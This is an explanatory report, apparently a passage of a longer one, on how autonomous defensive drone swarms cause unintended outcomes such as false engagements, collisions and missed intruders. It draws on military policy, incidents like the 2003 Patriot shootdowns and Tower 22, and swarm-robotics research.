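# Unintended outcomes in autonomous defensive drone swarms, and what testing can do about them

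## What is an autonomous defensive drone swarm, and what counts as an unintended outcome?

An autonomous defensive drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate to stop incoming drones or missiles, with little or no human decision for each interception. Armed forces and their suppliers are developing such swarms because air attacks have become cheap and numerous. On the night of 7 to 8 October 2026, Russia sent 142 strike drones at Ukraine, 82 of them jet-powered, according to UA.News' *Reusable SwarmShot interceptor drones are being developed in Europe*. A defence that needs one operator per interceptor struggles against so many drones, but software that makes the decisions instead may do things that nobody wanted.

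There is little public evidence on defensive swarms in combat. The definitions come mostly from policy documents, public accounts of how an engagement runs come from company demonstrations and one university laboratory, and the figures on the threat come from the war in Ukraine.

### What makes a group of drones a defensive swarm

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate mainly by reacting to one another and to their surroundings, and that people command as a group. UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms*, a 2020 brief from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, notes that the field has no agreed definition of a swarm and that two units could be enough in theory. The defining feature is that each robot runs the algorithm itself and exchanges information with the others, by radio or by observing them. A hundred drones that draw a logo over a stadium are not a swarm in this sense if each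 follows a path loaded before take-off.

In the most centralised arrangement that UNIDIR describes, a controller robot gives every other robot its task, and the robots do not collaborate directly. This barely counts as a swarm. The term better fits what UNIDIR calls ensemble-level control, where an operator broadcasts one command to the whole group and each drone works out its own part. The choice of arrangement affects how easily investigators can explain a mishap. They can trace a bad task back to a single controller, but when tasks result from many small reactions, the swarm may show emergent behaviour, which arises from the interactions and which nobody wrote into any single drone's program.

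People have to command the swarm as a group, since UNIDIR considers direct control of every unit counterproductive and most likely impossible. They give it a goal, a plan or a behaviour chosen from a library, along with limits on area and time. These limits also affect the swarm's behaviour, because when one drone has to turn back at a boundary, its neighbours adjust to cover its share of the sky.

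A defensive swarm protects a place, a vehicle or a group of people by intercepting incoming drones or missiles. "Defensive" refers to this task rather than the aircraft, since the same hardware may do quite different work. For example, the arms group CSG is developing an interceptor called SwarmShot with two American companies. It will start as an add-on to a small quadcopter bomber, and UA.News reports that the aircraft will suit either bombing or interception. The plan is for several of them to operate together as a defensive swarm.

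A weapon against drone swarms need not be a swarm itself. Business Standard's *Power arcade* (2026) reports that RTX, an American defence manufacturer, has demonstrated a version of its Coyote interceptor that loiters and defeats groups of drones.

### Who decides on each interception

Human involvement comes in three degrees: a person approves each engagement before it happens, watches and can veto it, or has no part once the system is running.

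Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous systems (DoD, 2023). A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find the candidates, track them, rank them and time the shot. An autonomous system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This category includes operator-supervised systems, in which someone can break off an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, so a swarm can be autonomous even if its operator can call it off. Academic writers more often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches these roughly to the semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories.

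For swarms, the line between operator approval and autonomy is less clear than the glossary suggests. A weapon remains semi-autonomous if the operator selects a specific group of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not if the operator selects only a general class of target. Just Security considers a drone swarm sent against a formation of tanks that scatters before the swarm arrives, and finds it uncertain whether the original approval still covers the individual tanks. The same problem can arise in the air. If an operator approves the interception of eight intruders flying together and they split up, software has to decide which objects on the radar belong to the original eight.

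The degree of autonomy is also partly a matter of policy. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security that the operator makes the final call on each target. The drones therefore reportedly run as semi-autonomous weapons, though they could plausibly run as autonomous ones. A commander might remove the approval requirement without changing the aircraft, so tests with human approval are weak evidence of how the same swarm behaves without it.

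These categories may change. Just Security reported in July 2026 that a White House memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

### One engagement, from detection to recovery

Thales, a French defence company, has presented a defensive swarm at a NATO meeting. The system has a protected zone, which intruders must not reach, and a buffer zone, where the drones can deal with them first.

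First, sensors detect an incoming object. In a test at a disused airbase in late September 2026, for example, the Dutch software company Intelic used its program, Nexus, to combine radars, sensors and cameras from several manufacturers, as Military Times' *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems ‘talk’ on Ukraine’s battlefield* (2026) reports.

The system then has to classify the object, which might be a hostile drone, a friendly one, an air ambulance or a large bird. At the Dutch airbase, a reconnaissance drone did this with image recognition. Objects in real attacks are harder to classify. The October raid on Ukraine, for example, included decoys among the strike drones.

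Once the system has a list of hostile objects, the swarm assigns a drone to each. This step distinguishes a swarm from a collection of interceptors. UNIDIR describes methods in which robots make such decisions among themselves by voting or by auction. In an auction, each drone calculates how well placed it is for a task, the best placed drone takes it, and the rest move on to the remaining tasks. If a message is lost, two drones may take the same intruder and leave another unassigned.

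The swarm then intercepts the intruder, ideally while the intruder is still inside the buffer zone. Interception doesn't have to destroy the drone. The DroneHunter F700 interceptor, for example, captures small drones in a tethered net, according to Business Standard. *Collaborative drone swarms for airspace protection* (2025), a University of Luxembourg project, aims to develop swarms that can also contain hostile drones and escort them away from sensitive areas.

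The last stage is recovery, when the surviving drones fly home and the swarm closes the gaps they left. A returning interceptor flies inward across the buffer zone, exactly as an intruder does, so the system has to tell the two apart.

NATO's counter-drone testing follows much the same chain. *Allies and industry test the latest counterdrone technology during NATO exercise* reports that, in the alliance's 2026 exercise, NATO's communications agency (NCIA) assessed how steadily systems hold a track, how well sensors connect to the command system, how well the systems identify what they detect, and how effective the whole chain is against representative drones.

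Thales trained its swarm in simulation. The University of Luxembourg explains the general technique, reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulated world, receives a score, and adjusts to score better. Training produces a learned policy, a rule for choosing actions that nobody wrote by hand. In the Luxembourg group's early runs, the drones tend to cluster and leave gaps in coverage, which gets a low score. After millions of runs, they spread out, adapt to failures and stay out of one another's way.

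How a swarm behaves depends heavily on the score used to train it. A surveillance drone may have to cover as much ground as possible, save its battery and stay in contact with the group, and these aims conflict. Traditional methods combine them into one score. Florian Felten, then a doctoral researcher in the Luxembourg group, worked on methods that keep the aims separate, so that the trade-off stays visible. In a defensive swarm, the aim of stopping every intruder conflicts with the aim of never touching anything else, and a single score can hide how much of one the training gave up for the other.

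The Thales tests used up to five intruders in simulation and two in real flight. That is enough to show that drones can divide targets among themselves and act on that division. But it is far fewer than the 142 attackers in one night, although those were spread over a whole country and no single swarm would have met them all.

### Why speed and numbers push towards autonomy

In Intelic's test, a person made the final decision to launch. The company's chief executive, Maurits Korthals Altes, told Military Times that the process could be fully autonomous, and that a commander facing a jet-propelled drone sometimes has only a few seconds to decide. He sells software for this purpose, so his word alone is not enough evidence.

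Simple arithmetic leads to a similar conclusion. Business Standard lists a Canadian interceptor with a range of up to 5 kilometres, for use against drones flying at up to 400 kilometres an hour. At that speed an intruder crosses the 5 kilometres in 45 seconds. If an operator needs ten seconds to look at each intruder and approve an interception, they can approve four before the first intruder arrives, and fewer in practice because the interceptor needs time to fly out. A fifth intruder in the same wave would therefore get through unexamined. More operators would help up to a point, but they would have to coordinate with one another at the same pace.

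A veto only partly solves the problem. The operator no longer has to approve each interception, but still has to notice a wrong one in time to stop it, which may be too much to ask when a dozen are under way at once. Approving interceptions as a group saves time but makes it less clear exactly what the operator has approved.

Communication limits also favor autonomy. EDR Magazine's *Thales demonstrates its capacity to deploy drone swarms*, which carries the company's account of flight tests in October 2024, identifies two limits on military drones: they usually need one operator each, and they need a secure datalink throughout the mission. If that link fails, a drone that needs approval from the ground cannot act, while an autonomous one can continue, whether its decisions are right or wrong.

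The Pentagon's directive reflects this pressure. Its chart for deciding which weapons need senior review has a separate question for operator-supervised systems that defend crewed platforms and installations against "time-critical or saturation attacks".

### What counts as an unintended outcome

An unintended outcome is a result that neither the designers nor the commanders wanted, whether the swarm acted wrongly or failed to act. Most fall into six kinds. The examples are hypothetical, except for the gap in the fifth, which the Luxembourg researchers saw early in training.

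- False engagement, the interception of something that was not a threat: the swarm brings down a police drone that strayed into the buffer zone.
- Harm from debris or from a missed interception: an interceptor stops its target over a street, and the wreckage falls on the people below.
- Collision within the swarm: two drones converge on the same intruder and hit each other.
- Leaving the assigned area: a drone pursues a retreating intruder into the approach path of a civilian airport.
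- Failing to defend: the drones bunch up on one side, and an intruder comes in through the gap on the other.
- Provoking a wider conflict: during a tense peacetime standoff the swarm destroys a neighbouring state's surveillance drone, and that state retaliates.

One event can be several kinds of unintended outcome. The drone that chases an intruder towards the airport has left its area and opened a gap in the defence, and it may go on to make a false engagement.

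The list is broader than the closest official term, "unintended engagement", which DoD defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. That definition covers the police drone and the people under the wreckage, but not the swarm that lets an attacker through, which falls under the directive's separate and much broader definition of "failure".

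False engagements and missed intruders both count as unintended outcomes because preventing one can cause the other. A swarm that never engages anything makes no false engagements, but it also protects nobody. DoD's glossary defines the aim as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job. A report that a defensive swarm made no false engagements in a test should therefore also state how many intruders it stopped.

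### Verification, validation, scenario and environment

Engineers verify a system like this by checking that it meets its written requirements. They validate it by checking that the requirements, and what is built to them, serve the system's actual purpose in real conditions.

A swarm can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, designers might expect intruders at 180 kilometres an hour, or 50 metres a second, and plan for a swarm that needs 30 seconds from detection at the outer edge of the buffer zone to interception. They would make the zone 1.5 kilometres wide, which is just enough, and require the swarm to stop any intruder flying at up to 180 kilometres an hour within 30 seconds. Even if verification succeeded completely, a jet-powered drone at 400 kilometres an hour would cross the buffer zone in about 13 seconds and reach the protected zone while the swarm was still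 getting into position. The program would have no bug and every drone would have met its specification, but the requirement itself would be wrong, and only validation could have found that mistake.

Tests serve both purposes, and each test combines a scenario with an environment. The scenario is the course of events, including how many intruders come, from which direction, and what else is flying. The environment is the set of conditions, such as terrain, weather, radio interference and background air traffic. For example, a team might test a scenario with two intruders from the north and a rescue helicopter nearby, first on a clear day over flat ground and then in fog among hills with a poor radio link. The same scenario can produce different results in the two environments.

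A programme can test many or large scenarios without testing them in a realistic environment, and vice versa. The Luxembourg researchers can simulate millions of missions, but their first physical tests take place in a controlled indoor space with small drones. UNIDIR warned in 2020 that success in a laboratory or in controlled airspace is only the beginning, because an uncontrolled and possibly hostile environment presents many more challenges. Thales made the usual trade-off when it moved from five simulated intruders to two flown ones, using a smaller scenario in a more realistic environment.

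## Is unintended behaviour the main hazard?

Testers of a defensive swarm look mostly for unintended results. Their tests are very useful if such results are the main hazard, but less so if the greater danger is that someone deliberately misuses a swarm that works as intended. There is a fairly good case that unintended results are the main hazard when the swarm is used only for defence and its owner is accountable to someone, but that case weakens quickly if either condition fails.

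None of the relevant incidents involved an autonomous swarm. The evidence comes from an older automated air defence system, from soldiers and crews who fought drones by hand or with some help from software, and from a public dispute in early 2026 about AI in weapons.

### The argument that it is

Artillery does its worst harm when it works as intended, whereas a defensive swarm that works as intended harms few people because the drones it wrecks or captures have nobody aboard. Most of the remaining risk comes from errors that could cause serious harm, such as a false engagement, falling wreckage or a missed intruder.

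The last step is weak because "somewhere else" includes more than error. An owner might order the swarm to do harm, or lose control of it to someone who does. The argument therefore needs the further premise that the owner uses the swarm only for its task and keeps control of it.

"Main" is also ambiguous, because it could mean most frequent or most severe. A swarm might mistakenly destroy a friendly drone every week, but its owner would do more harm by deliberately using it to attack a crowd once.

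The answer also depends on what counts as an unintended outcome, since the term includes failing to act. If every successful attack counts, the claim that unintended behaviour is the main hazard becomes nearly true by definition. A fairer count would include attacks that the swarm could have stopped but didn't, but not attacks on places for which nobody had bought enough interceptors.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

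In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, over the terms for military use of the model. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued for autonomy on a podcast. His plainest example was a laser that could take down drones autonomously while soldiers on a military base slept, and he asked who could oppose that. He also imagined a Chinese hypersonic missile that left the United States 90 seconds to respond. A human operator might be unable to identify the target by eye. He argued that an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would take place in space against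 an incoming missile. Michael said the military was developing procedures that would permit different levels of autonomy depending on the risk.

Anthropic's chief executive had already set out the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable general models, are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that supplying them for that purpose would put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that such weapons cannot be trusted to show the judgement of professional troops without proper oversight, and that the necessary guardrails do not exist today. He said Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon did not accept.

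Amodei and Michael agree on more than the tone of their quarrel suggests. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons vital to defending democracy and wrote that fully autonomous ones may prove critical too. Michael said that autonomy will "someday" be real and that the military is seeing early versions of it. He also said that Anthropic had offered him one exception for the hypersonic missile and another for a drone swarm scenario. He objected to relying on exceptions because he could not predict every use the military might need over the next 20 years.

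Anthropic disputes parts of this account. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* describes another dispute between the two sides, over an earlier conversation about a nuclear missile. A defence official recalled Amodei answering, in effect, that the military could call the company and they would work it out. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "patently false" and said the company had agreed to the use of Claude for missile defence. Anthropic did not rule out the defensive use in either version. Much of the disagreement was about who decides, and whether permission should cover all lawful uses in advance.

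Neither man's argument settles how dangerous a defensive swarm would be. Each was defending a negotiating position, and Amodei's statement includes no failure rates for any weapon. His claim is about general models such as Claude, while the University of Luxembourg's swarm runs a learned policy trained for one narrow job. That policy might be more reliable than a general model, or it might fail in other ways. Michael's claim of low risk depends on the target really being on its way to hit you, which a person or software has to establish first.

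### Five rival hazards

A swarm that works as intended can still be deliberately misused. Suppose a government buys one to protect a stadium, then uses it to bring down the camera drones that journalists fly over a protest. Every interceptor would perform exactly as its tests predicted. Misuse would be a larger hazard than unintended behaviour wherever a few officials can change what counts as a target and no court, parliament or newspaper is likely to find out. Concern about misuse was part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw policy on AI weapons during the Biden administration, told reporters that the company worried about misuse of its technology, while the Pentagon did not trust it to be a reliable vendor.

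An owner can also convert a swarm to attack, which may take little effort if the aircraft was built for both roles, as SwarmShot was. Once a swarm is used against people, the argument from harmless intentions no longer applies, because harm is the intended effect. Conversion would be a larger hazard than unintended behaviour if the interceptors carried a payload that worked equally well against people and only an order or a software setting kept them on defence. An interceptor that catches drones in a net would be much less useful for attacking people.

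An arms race is harder to separate from error. SecurityWeek reports that the Pentagon wants greater autonomy for armed drone swarms partly to compete with China, which could also build them. If each side expects the other to drop human approval first, both have a reason to drop it early and to test less. The race would be a larger hazard than error if it caused attacks or wars. But some of its damage would come from false engagements and collisions by swarms that armies had fielded too soon.

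Hostile takeover is a danger because an operator commands all the drones in a swarm together, so an intruder with the operator's access could redirect every drone at once. The danger grows with the number of swarms that run the same software and with the harm each drone can do. Takeover would be a greater danger than ordinary error if a single intrusion could switch off or redirect the defences of many sites just as an attack began. None of the incidents described below included a takeover, but that is weak reassurance because most of the defences in them relied on people far more than a networked swarm would.

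Finally, the defence may be too weak. Rejecting a swarm because it might make mistakes leaves a site exposed to attacks the swarm might have stopped. This is the greater hazard where attacks are frequent and few friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby. Over a camp in peacetime, mistaken interceptions may be the greater hazard, because when real attackers are rare, most of the interceptions made by even a fairly accurate defence can be mistakes.

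Testing helps with error and some kinds of weakness, and security testing can make a swarm harder to take over. Good tests are therefore useful even if misuse is the greater danger, though they do almost nothing to stop an owner who intends harm.

### Patriot in 2003

Accident records are a biased way to compare harm from unintended behaviour with harm from intended use. Someone holds an inquiry when a missile kills an ally, but usually not when a government uses a defence exactly as it wished. The records can show that serious errors happen and how, but they will tend to overstate the share of total harm that errors cause.

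The best-documented case is Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system with semi-automatic and automatic modes. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked with it in the late 1970s, writes in a 2017 paper for the American think tank CNAS that Patriot was one of the first American tactical systems to bring "lethal autonomy" into combat. By this he means the ability to apply lethal force with little direct human oversight.

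On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, the Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system tracked the Tornado and displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying directly at them. The system sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a radio challenge that equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer, and received no reply. The track now met every criterion for a hostile missile. The Patriot crew followed their rules of engagement and fired in self-defence.

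Software classified the aircraft as a missile and people fired on it, but they had little time and little other information. According to FlightGlobal, the operators were newly trained, had to monitor up to 50 tracks, and had less than a minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that three minutes passed between the classification and the destruction of the aircraft. It also reports that the software could mistake a Tornado for a missile because its criteria were very broad, as they had to cover missiles from all over the world.

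Caplin (2004), then a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery's misidentification was the immediate cause but that no single cause was to blame. The Tornado's IFF had failed, and FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure, although the equipment seemed to the aircrew to be working normally. The same article describes the battery as operating in "autonomous mode" but links this to the state of its communications, so the phrase is not evidence that a computer decided to fire.

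Michael's reasoning about missiles would have fitted this engagement well, because the crew believed they were stopping something coming to hit them. Every safeguard then depended on an incorrect classification.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the American defence secretary, examined three Patriot incidents from March and April 2003. One was the Tornado incident, and another killed an American pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In the third, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and its pilot bombed the Patriot's radar in response. This third incident is instructive for swarms because the machine's error led to a second error by a human who had good reason to feel threatened.

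The task force concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy, which probably contributed to the shootdowns, and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reports. It also found that the system for identifying friend or foe (IFF) had performed poorly and that the forces could not combine Patriot's radar picture with data from other sensors. The IFF faults were already well known, Fox News notes, but nobody had corrected them. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the task force as saying that it "remains puzzled" that the deficiency never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

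The U.S. Army Research Laboratory counts two fratricides, or 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war. That implies only about eleven engagements, so the percentage is a poor guide to other conflicts. Still, a defensive system with accountable owners killed three people on its own side, and no other episode supports as strongly the argument that error is the main hazard. It provides no evidence about coordination mistakes among drones, because Patriot is not a drone swarm.

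### Friendly fire in 2026

Friendly fire still brings down crewed aircraft. On 2 March 2026, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a press release from CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East.

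The press release does not specify the weapon, though "air defences" might suggest a missile battery with automatic functions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who believe that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. If they are right, the case is one of human error under pressure, since an F/A-18 has a pilot, and automation played a small part at most. The military was still investigating when the magazine published the article.

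A few days earlier, on 26 February, the American military had used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone near the Mexican border. The drone turned out to belong to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the American border agency, according to the Associated Press (Funk and Toropin, 2026). Officials confirmed to The War Zone that the drone was small and that the laser was a LOCUST, made by AeroVironment (*Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*, 2026).

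DroneXL (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the military fired on an unknown aircraft because CBP had not told the Pentagon that it was flying. This account is consistent with a human decision to fire, but it does not make clear how much of the tracking and aiming the laser did by itself. Without that notice from CBP, an autonomous laser would also have faced an unknown drone, probably with less time for anyone to phone and check.

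Accounts conflict about another laser firing two weeks earlier, near Fort Bliss in Texas. CBP fired that laser and hit nothing, according to the Associated Press report in OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). DroneXL writes that the laser brought down metallic balloons, and that aviation authorities closed El Paso's airport for roughly eight hours and 14 flights did not leave. In both accounts, nobody lost an aircraft, and the main disruption came from the precautions that followed.

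### Drones that bring down their own side's drones

In the closest public parallel to a false engagement by a defensive swarm, a Ukrainian crew flying interceptor drones brought down a Switchblade 600, an American-made strike drone that its own side had launched. The Ukrainian news site Новини Донбасу published an explanation by Serhii Beskrestnov, a specialist in radio and electronic warfare, but this is not an official finding.

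The Switchblade was heading for an important target when Ukrainian jamming cut its control link. It flew back to a reserve point, as programmed, and circled near Ukrainian positions. A monitoring system marked it as hostile, and the interceptor crew mistook it for a Russian V2U drone and destroyed it.

People flew the interceptors, and it is unclear how far software was responsible for the wrong label. Even so, swarm designers would recognise the sequence. The jammers worked as intended, and the Switchblade followed a sensible rule for a lost link, but together these put a friendly drone where an enemy drone might be and made it behave as one might. Beskrestnov adds that crews have seconds to identify a target, that different drones look much alike, and that commanders want immediate results. He expects such cases to become more common unless Ukraine introduces a reliable way for drones to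 identify themselves.

Losses from friendly fire and friendly jamming may already be common. UNIAN's *Українські бійці в хаосі війни знищують власні дрони, "щоб перестрахуватися"*, which summarises reporting by Business Insider, quotes Mykyta Rozhkov of the drone maker Frontline Robotics. He calls them one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front, though nobody appears to know how many losses they cause.

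Some of these losses are deliberate. Soldiers told Business Insider that they sometimes shoot at any drone they see, jam all radio-controlled drones, or cut the cables of fibre-optic ones. Rozhkov thinks this is reasonable when something that looks like a drone is less than 100 metres away and approaching. Soldiers who do this know the drone may be friendly and accept that risk, so it would be odd to call the loss wholly unintended. A commander who set a swarm to fire as readily could not fairly blame the software for similar losses.

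The Ukrainian cases support the claim that errors are frequent but weaken the claim that they are grave. When the wrong target has nobody aboard, the usual loss is an expensive machine and its mission. The deaths in 2003 occurred because a defence meant to stop missiles hit crewed aircraft. For a defensive swarm, mistaking a crewed aircraft for a drone is therefore far more serious than mistaking one drone for another.

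### The shots at Borris

On 28 September 2025, Danish soldiers fired 43 shots into the evening sky over the Borris firing range. They were protecting Ukrainian trainees at the camp and believed they were shooting at a drone. The decision to fire involved no automation. Copenhagen Airport had suspended flights six days earlier after reports of unknown objects, and the soldiers' unit had seen what it believed were drones over the camp in the days before the shooting.

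The armed forces first said the shooting happened at 20.20, about ten minutes after a Norwegian airliner had flown over. The broadcaster TV 2 then found evidence of earlier shots, according to sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026). A resident had sent a message at 20.09 about soldiers shooting at a plane over the camp, and radar data placed the airliner directly above the camp between 20.06 and 20.07.

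The army revised its account on 1 October 2026. It now places the shots between 20.06 and 20.08, while the airliner was passing, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026). It had reached the same estimate before publishing the later time in November 2025, and it does not explain the change in its new report. In a statement quoted in Swissinfo's *Las Fuerzas Armadas danesas admiten fallos en un informe*, the army is more cautious, conceding only that it cannot rule out an overlap.

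The army maintains that the soldiers fired in a completely different direction, at one or more objects that were probably drones. It also argues that they could not have hit the airliner, because their ammunition reached a height of about 1,900 metres at most, while the aircraft flew at 2,100 metres and came no closer to them than about 2,700 metres. Swissinfo and sUAS News both report that the aircraft flew at 2,800 metres, which would make a hit even less likely.

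It remains uncertain whether any drone was at Borris. In June 2026 the armed forces concluded that drones had flown over Danish military sites several times the previous September. But The Straits Times' *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026) reports that, after nine months of investigation, the police could neither confirm nor rule out drones at the airport. The engagement at Borris may therefore have been a justified response to a real intruder, or a false engagement that missed.

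By the army's own figures, the passengers would have been safe even if the soldiers had aimed at them, because the bullets could not climb high enough. An interceptor drone with a range of several kilometres might be able to reach them. However, a swarm might also keep a precise log of when it fired and at what, which would have spared the Danish army a year of argument about when its soldiers fired.

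### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit Tower 22, a small American outpost in Jordan, while most of its 350 troops were asleep. It killed three soldiers and wounded more than 70 people. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) reported a preliminary explanation from unnamed officials that the defenders might have confused the attack drone with an American one returning to the base at the same time.

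The Army's later investigation found a more complicated sequence of events, according to a Washington Post account of the heavily redacted report carried by Stars and Stripes (2025). At 5.30 in the morning the watch team was following the American drone as it finished its flight. At 5.31, four minutes before the explosion, an unknown object appeared on the radar display from the south. The team kept watching the American drone and kept its surveillance camera on it, and nobody assessed the new object as a threat. Some of those on watch said they had noticed only two objects, which they took to be birds or too distant to matter.

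The friendly drone probably distracted the crew, but the investigators did not conclude that anyone had positively identified the attacker as friendly. They blamed the crew's failure to examine the unknown object, along with poor training, exhaustion and confusion about who could give orders. The radars displayed objects without classifying them as drones, and there was very little other automation that could have contributed to the failure.

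The outpost was also poorly defended. Four months earlier, Army Central, the command responsible for the region, had refused its request for a system that could shoot drones down, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training. It had also refused a better radar. Tower 22 had only electronic equipment for disabling or diverting drones. Some of the harm therefore came from a weakness that commanders had knowingly accepted, and the rest came from error, since the crew had about four minutes in which they could at least have sent people to the bunkers.

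Michael's example of a laser guarding sleeping soldiers fits Tower 22 almost exactly. An autonomous defence would have avoided human fatigue at the end of a twelve-hour shift and doubt about the authority to act. But it would have needed to destroy one drone and spare another that was landing at about the same time, and the base's radars could not even distinguish drones from other objects.

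## How does a swarm come to do what nobody intended?

People made most of the mistakes at Tower 22 and in the other incidents, often because they were rushed, tired or badly informed. A swarm that operates without people can go wrong in different ways. In four of the five mechanisms described here, every drone can follow its program exactly while the swarm does something nobody wanted. The other requires a drone to break down.

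The evidence comes from arithmetic, laboratory trials with small wheeled robots, simulations of interceptor drones, and experiments on AI programs that write code. None of it comes from a defensive swarm in service.

### Rare threats among harmless objects

Suppose a swarm's sensors track 1,000 objects in a month, 5 of them hostile. Suppose also that its classifier, the software that sorts hostile objects from harmless ones, is right 99% of the time on each kind. It will flag about 5 hostile objects and about 10 harmless ones (1% of 995). About two out of three alarms are therefore false, and a swarm that acts on every alarm will engage about 10 harmless objects that month.

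If 500 of the 1,000 objects are hostile instead, as they might be near a front line during a heavy raid, the same classifier flags 495 hostile objects and 5 harmless ones, so only 1% of its alarms are false. Its alarms are therefore safe to act on during the raid but dangerous to act on in the quiet month. "Safe" here refers only to false engagements, since the classifier also misses about 5 attackers during the raid, whereas it would probably miss none in the quiet month.

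Testers can easily overlook how much the share of false alarms depends on the mix of objects. If they show the classifier equal numbers of hostile and harmless objects, they will find that 1% of its alarms are false, and may expect the same over a peacetime camp. To match that rate in the quiet month, the classifier could mistake only about one harmless object in 20,000 for a hostile one.

A second check would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. A second sensor that was right 99% of the time would dismiss nearly all of the ten false alarms and confirm nearly all of the true ones. But two checks often fail on the same object. A camera and a radar may both misclassify a friendly drone as hostile if the enemy flies the same type. In Ukraine, the returning Switchblade misled both a monitoring system and the crew that shot it down.

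### Sound rules that combine badly

Swarms depend on emergent behaviour for much of what they do well. *Swarm Engineering*, an article from SPIE, the international society for optics and photonics, describes a standard puzzle in which wolves hunt a moose. Each wolf follows two rules, which are to move towards the moose and to move away from other wolves. As the wolves close in, they spread into a circle around the moose, although they have no rule for forming one.

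Bjerknes and Winfield's *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* describes a more surprising case with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. Each robot could detect whether light from an infrared beacon reached it, and the robots at the front cast a shadow on those behind. The robots kept a minimum distance from one another, which was slightly larger for robots in the light than for those in the shadow. They turned back towards the middle of the group after 2.5 seconds without having to avoid anything. Together these rules made the group move towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute, though no robot could sense the beacon's direction. The effect needed at least five robots.

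Unwanted behaviour can arise in the same way. For example, two drones might guard neighbouring sectors, each with one rule to chase the nearest intruder and another to stay in its sector when no intruder is near. Each rule makes sense alone. But if an intruder flies in along the line between the sectors, it is the nearest intruder to both drones, so both chase it and leave a gap for a second intruder. If the drones also have a rule to keep apart, they may both swerve as they converge and lose the first intruder as well. Nothing has malfunctioned, so checking each drone separately would reveal no fault.

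Simulations of interceptors show similar conflicts. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) pitted three net-carrying drones against one evading drone in a simulated arena. They ran 10,000 ten-second chases for each combination of pursuit and evasion methods. Gavin works at Thales, the company behind the swarm demonstration described earlier.

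One pursuit method was a guidance rule designed for a single interceptor. Three drones using it caught the most capable evader in only 2.9% of chases. About 70% of chases ended with a pursuer crashing, because the rule ignored the arena's edges and the other pursuers. Another method pulled each drone towards the target and pushed it away from its partners and the arena's edges. The pursuers then seldom crashed, but they trailed behind the evader and caught it in 0.5% of chases. Combining the two methods raised the catch rate to 20%, but pursuers still crashed in about 40% of chases.

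The opportunities for such conflicts grow faster than the number of drones. A swarm of n drones contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 drones form 45 pairs and 100 drones form 4,950, which is 110 times as many. Groups of three or more add further opportunities.

That figure overstates the difficulty if each drone reacts only to those nearby. Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, point out that only a limited number of neighbours can fit around a robot, whether the swarm has 100 members or 10,000. But the neighbours change as the drones move, so many different pairs may meet during a long mission, some in circumstances that no test covered.

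Communication delay can also change how a swarm behaves. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) cites work by Kolon and Schwartz, who found that colliding swarms could flock, circle or scatter, depending on the delay, how strongly members reacted to one another, and the geometry of the collision. A swarm tested with a fast radio link may therefore behave differently with a slow one. According to SPIE, engineers still have no reliable way to direct individual drones that guarantees how the whole swarm will behave.

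### Drones that only half fail

A drone that fails completely may do less harm to a swarm than one that still partly works. Winfield and Nembrini concluded this from a failure mode and effect analysis, in which engineers list the faults they can think of and trace what each would do. The robots in their swarm stayed together by radio, moved towards a beacon and surrounded it. They considered six faults and five group behaviours, or 30 combinations, and assumed that each fault affected only one or a few robots. Fifteen combinations had no effect on the swarm, nine had minor effects and six had serious effects.

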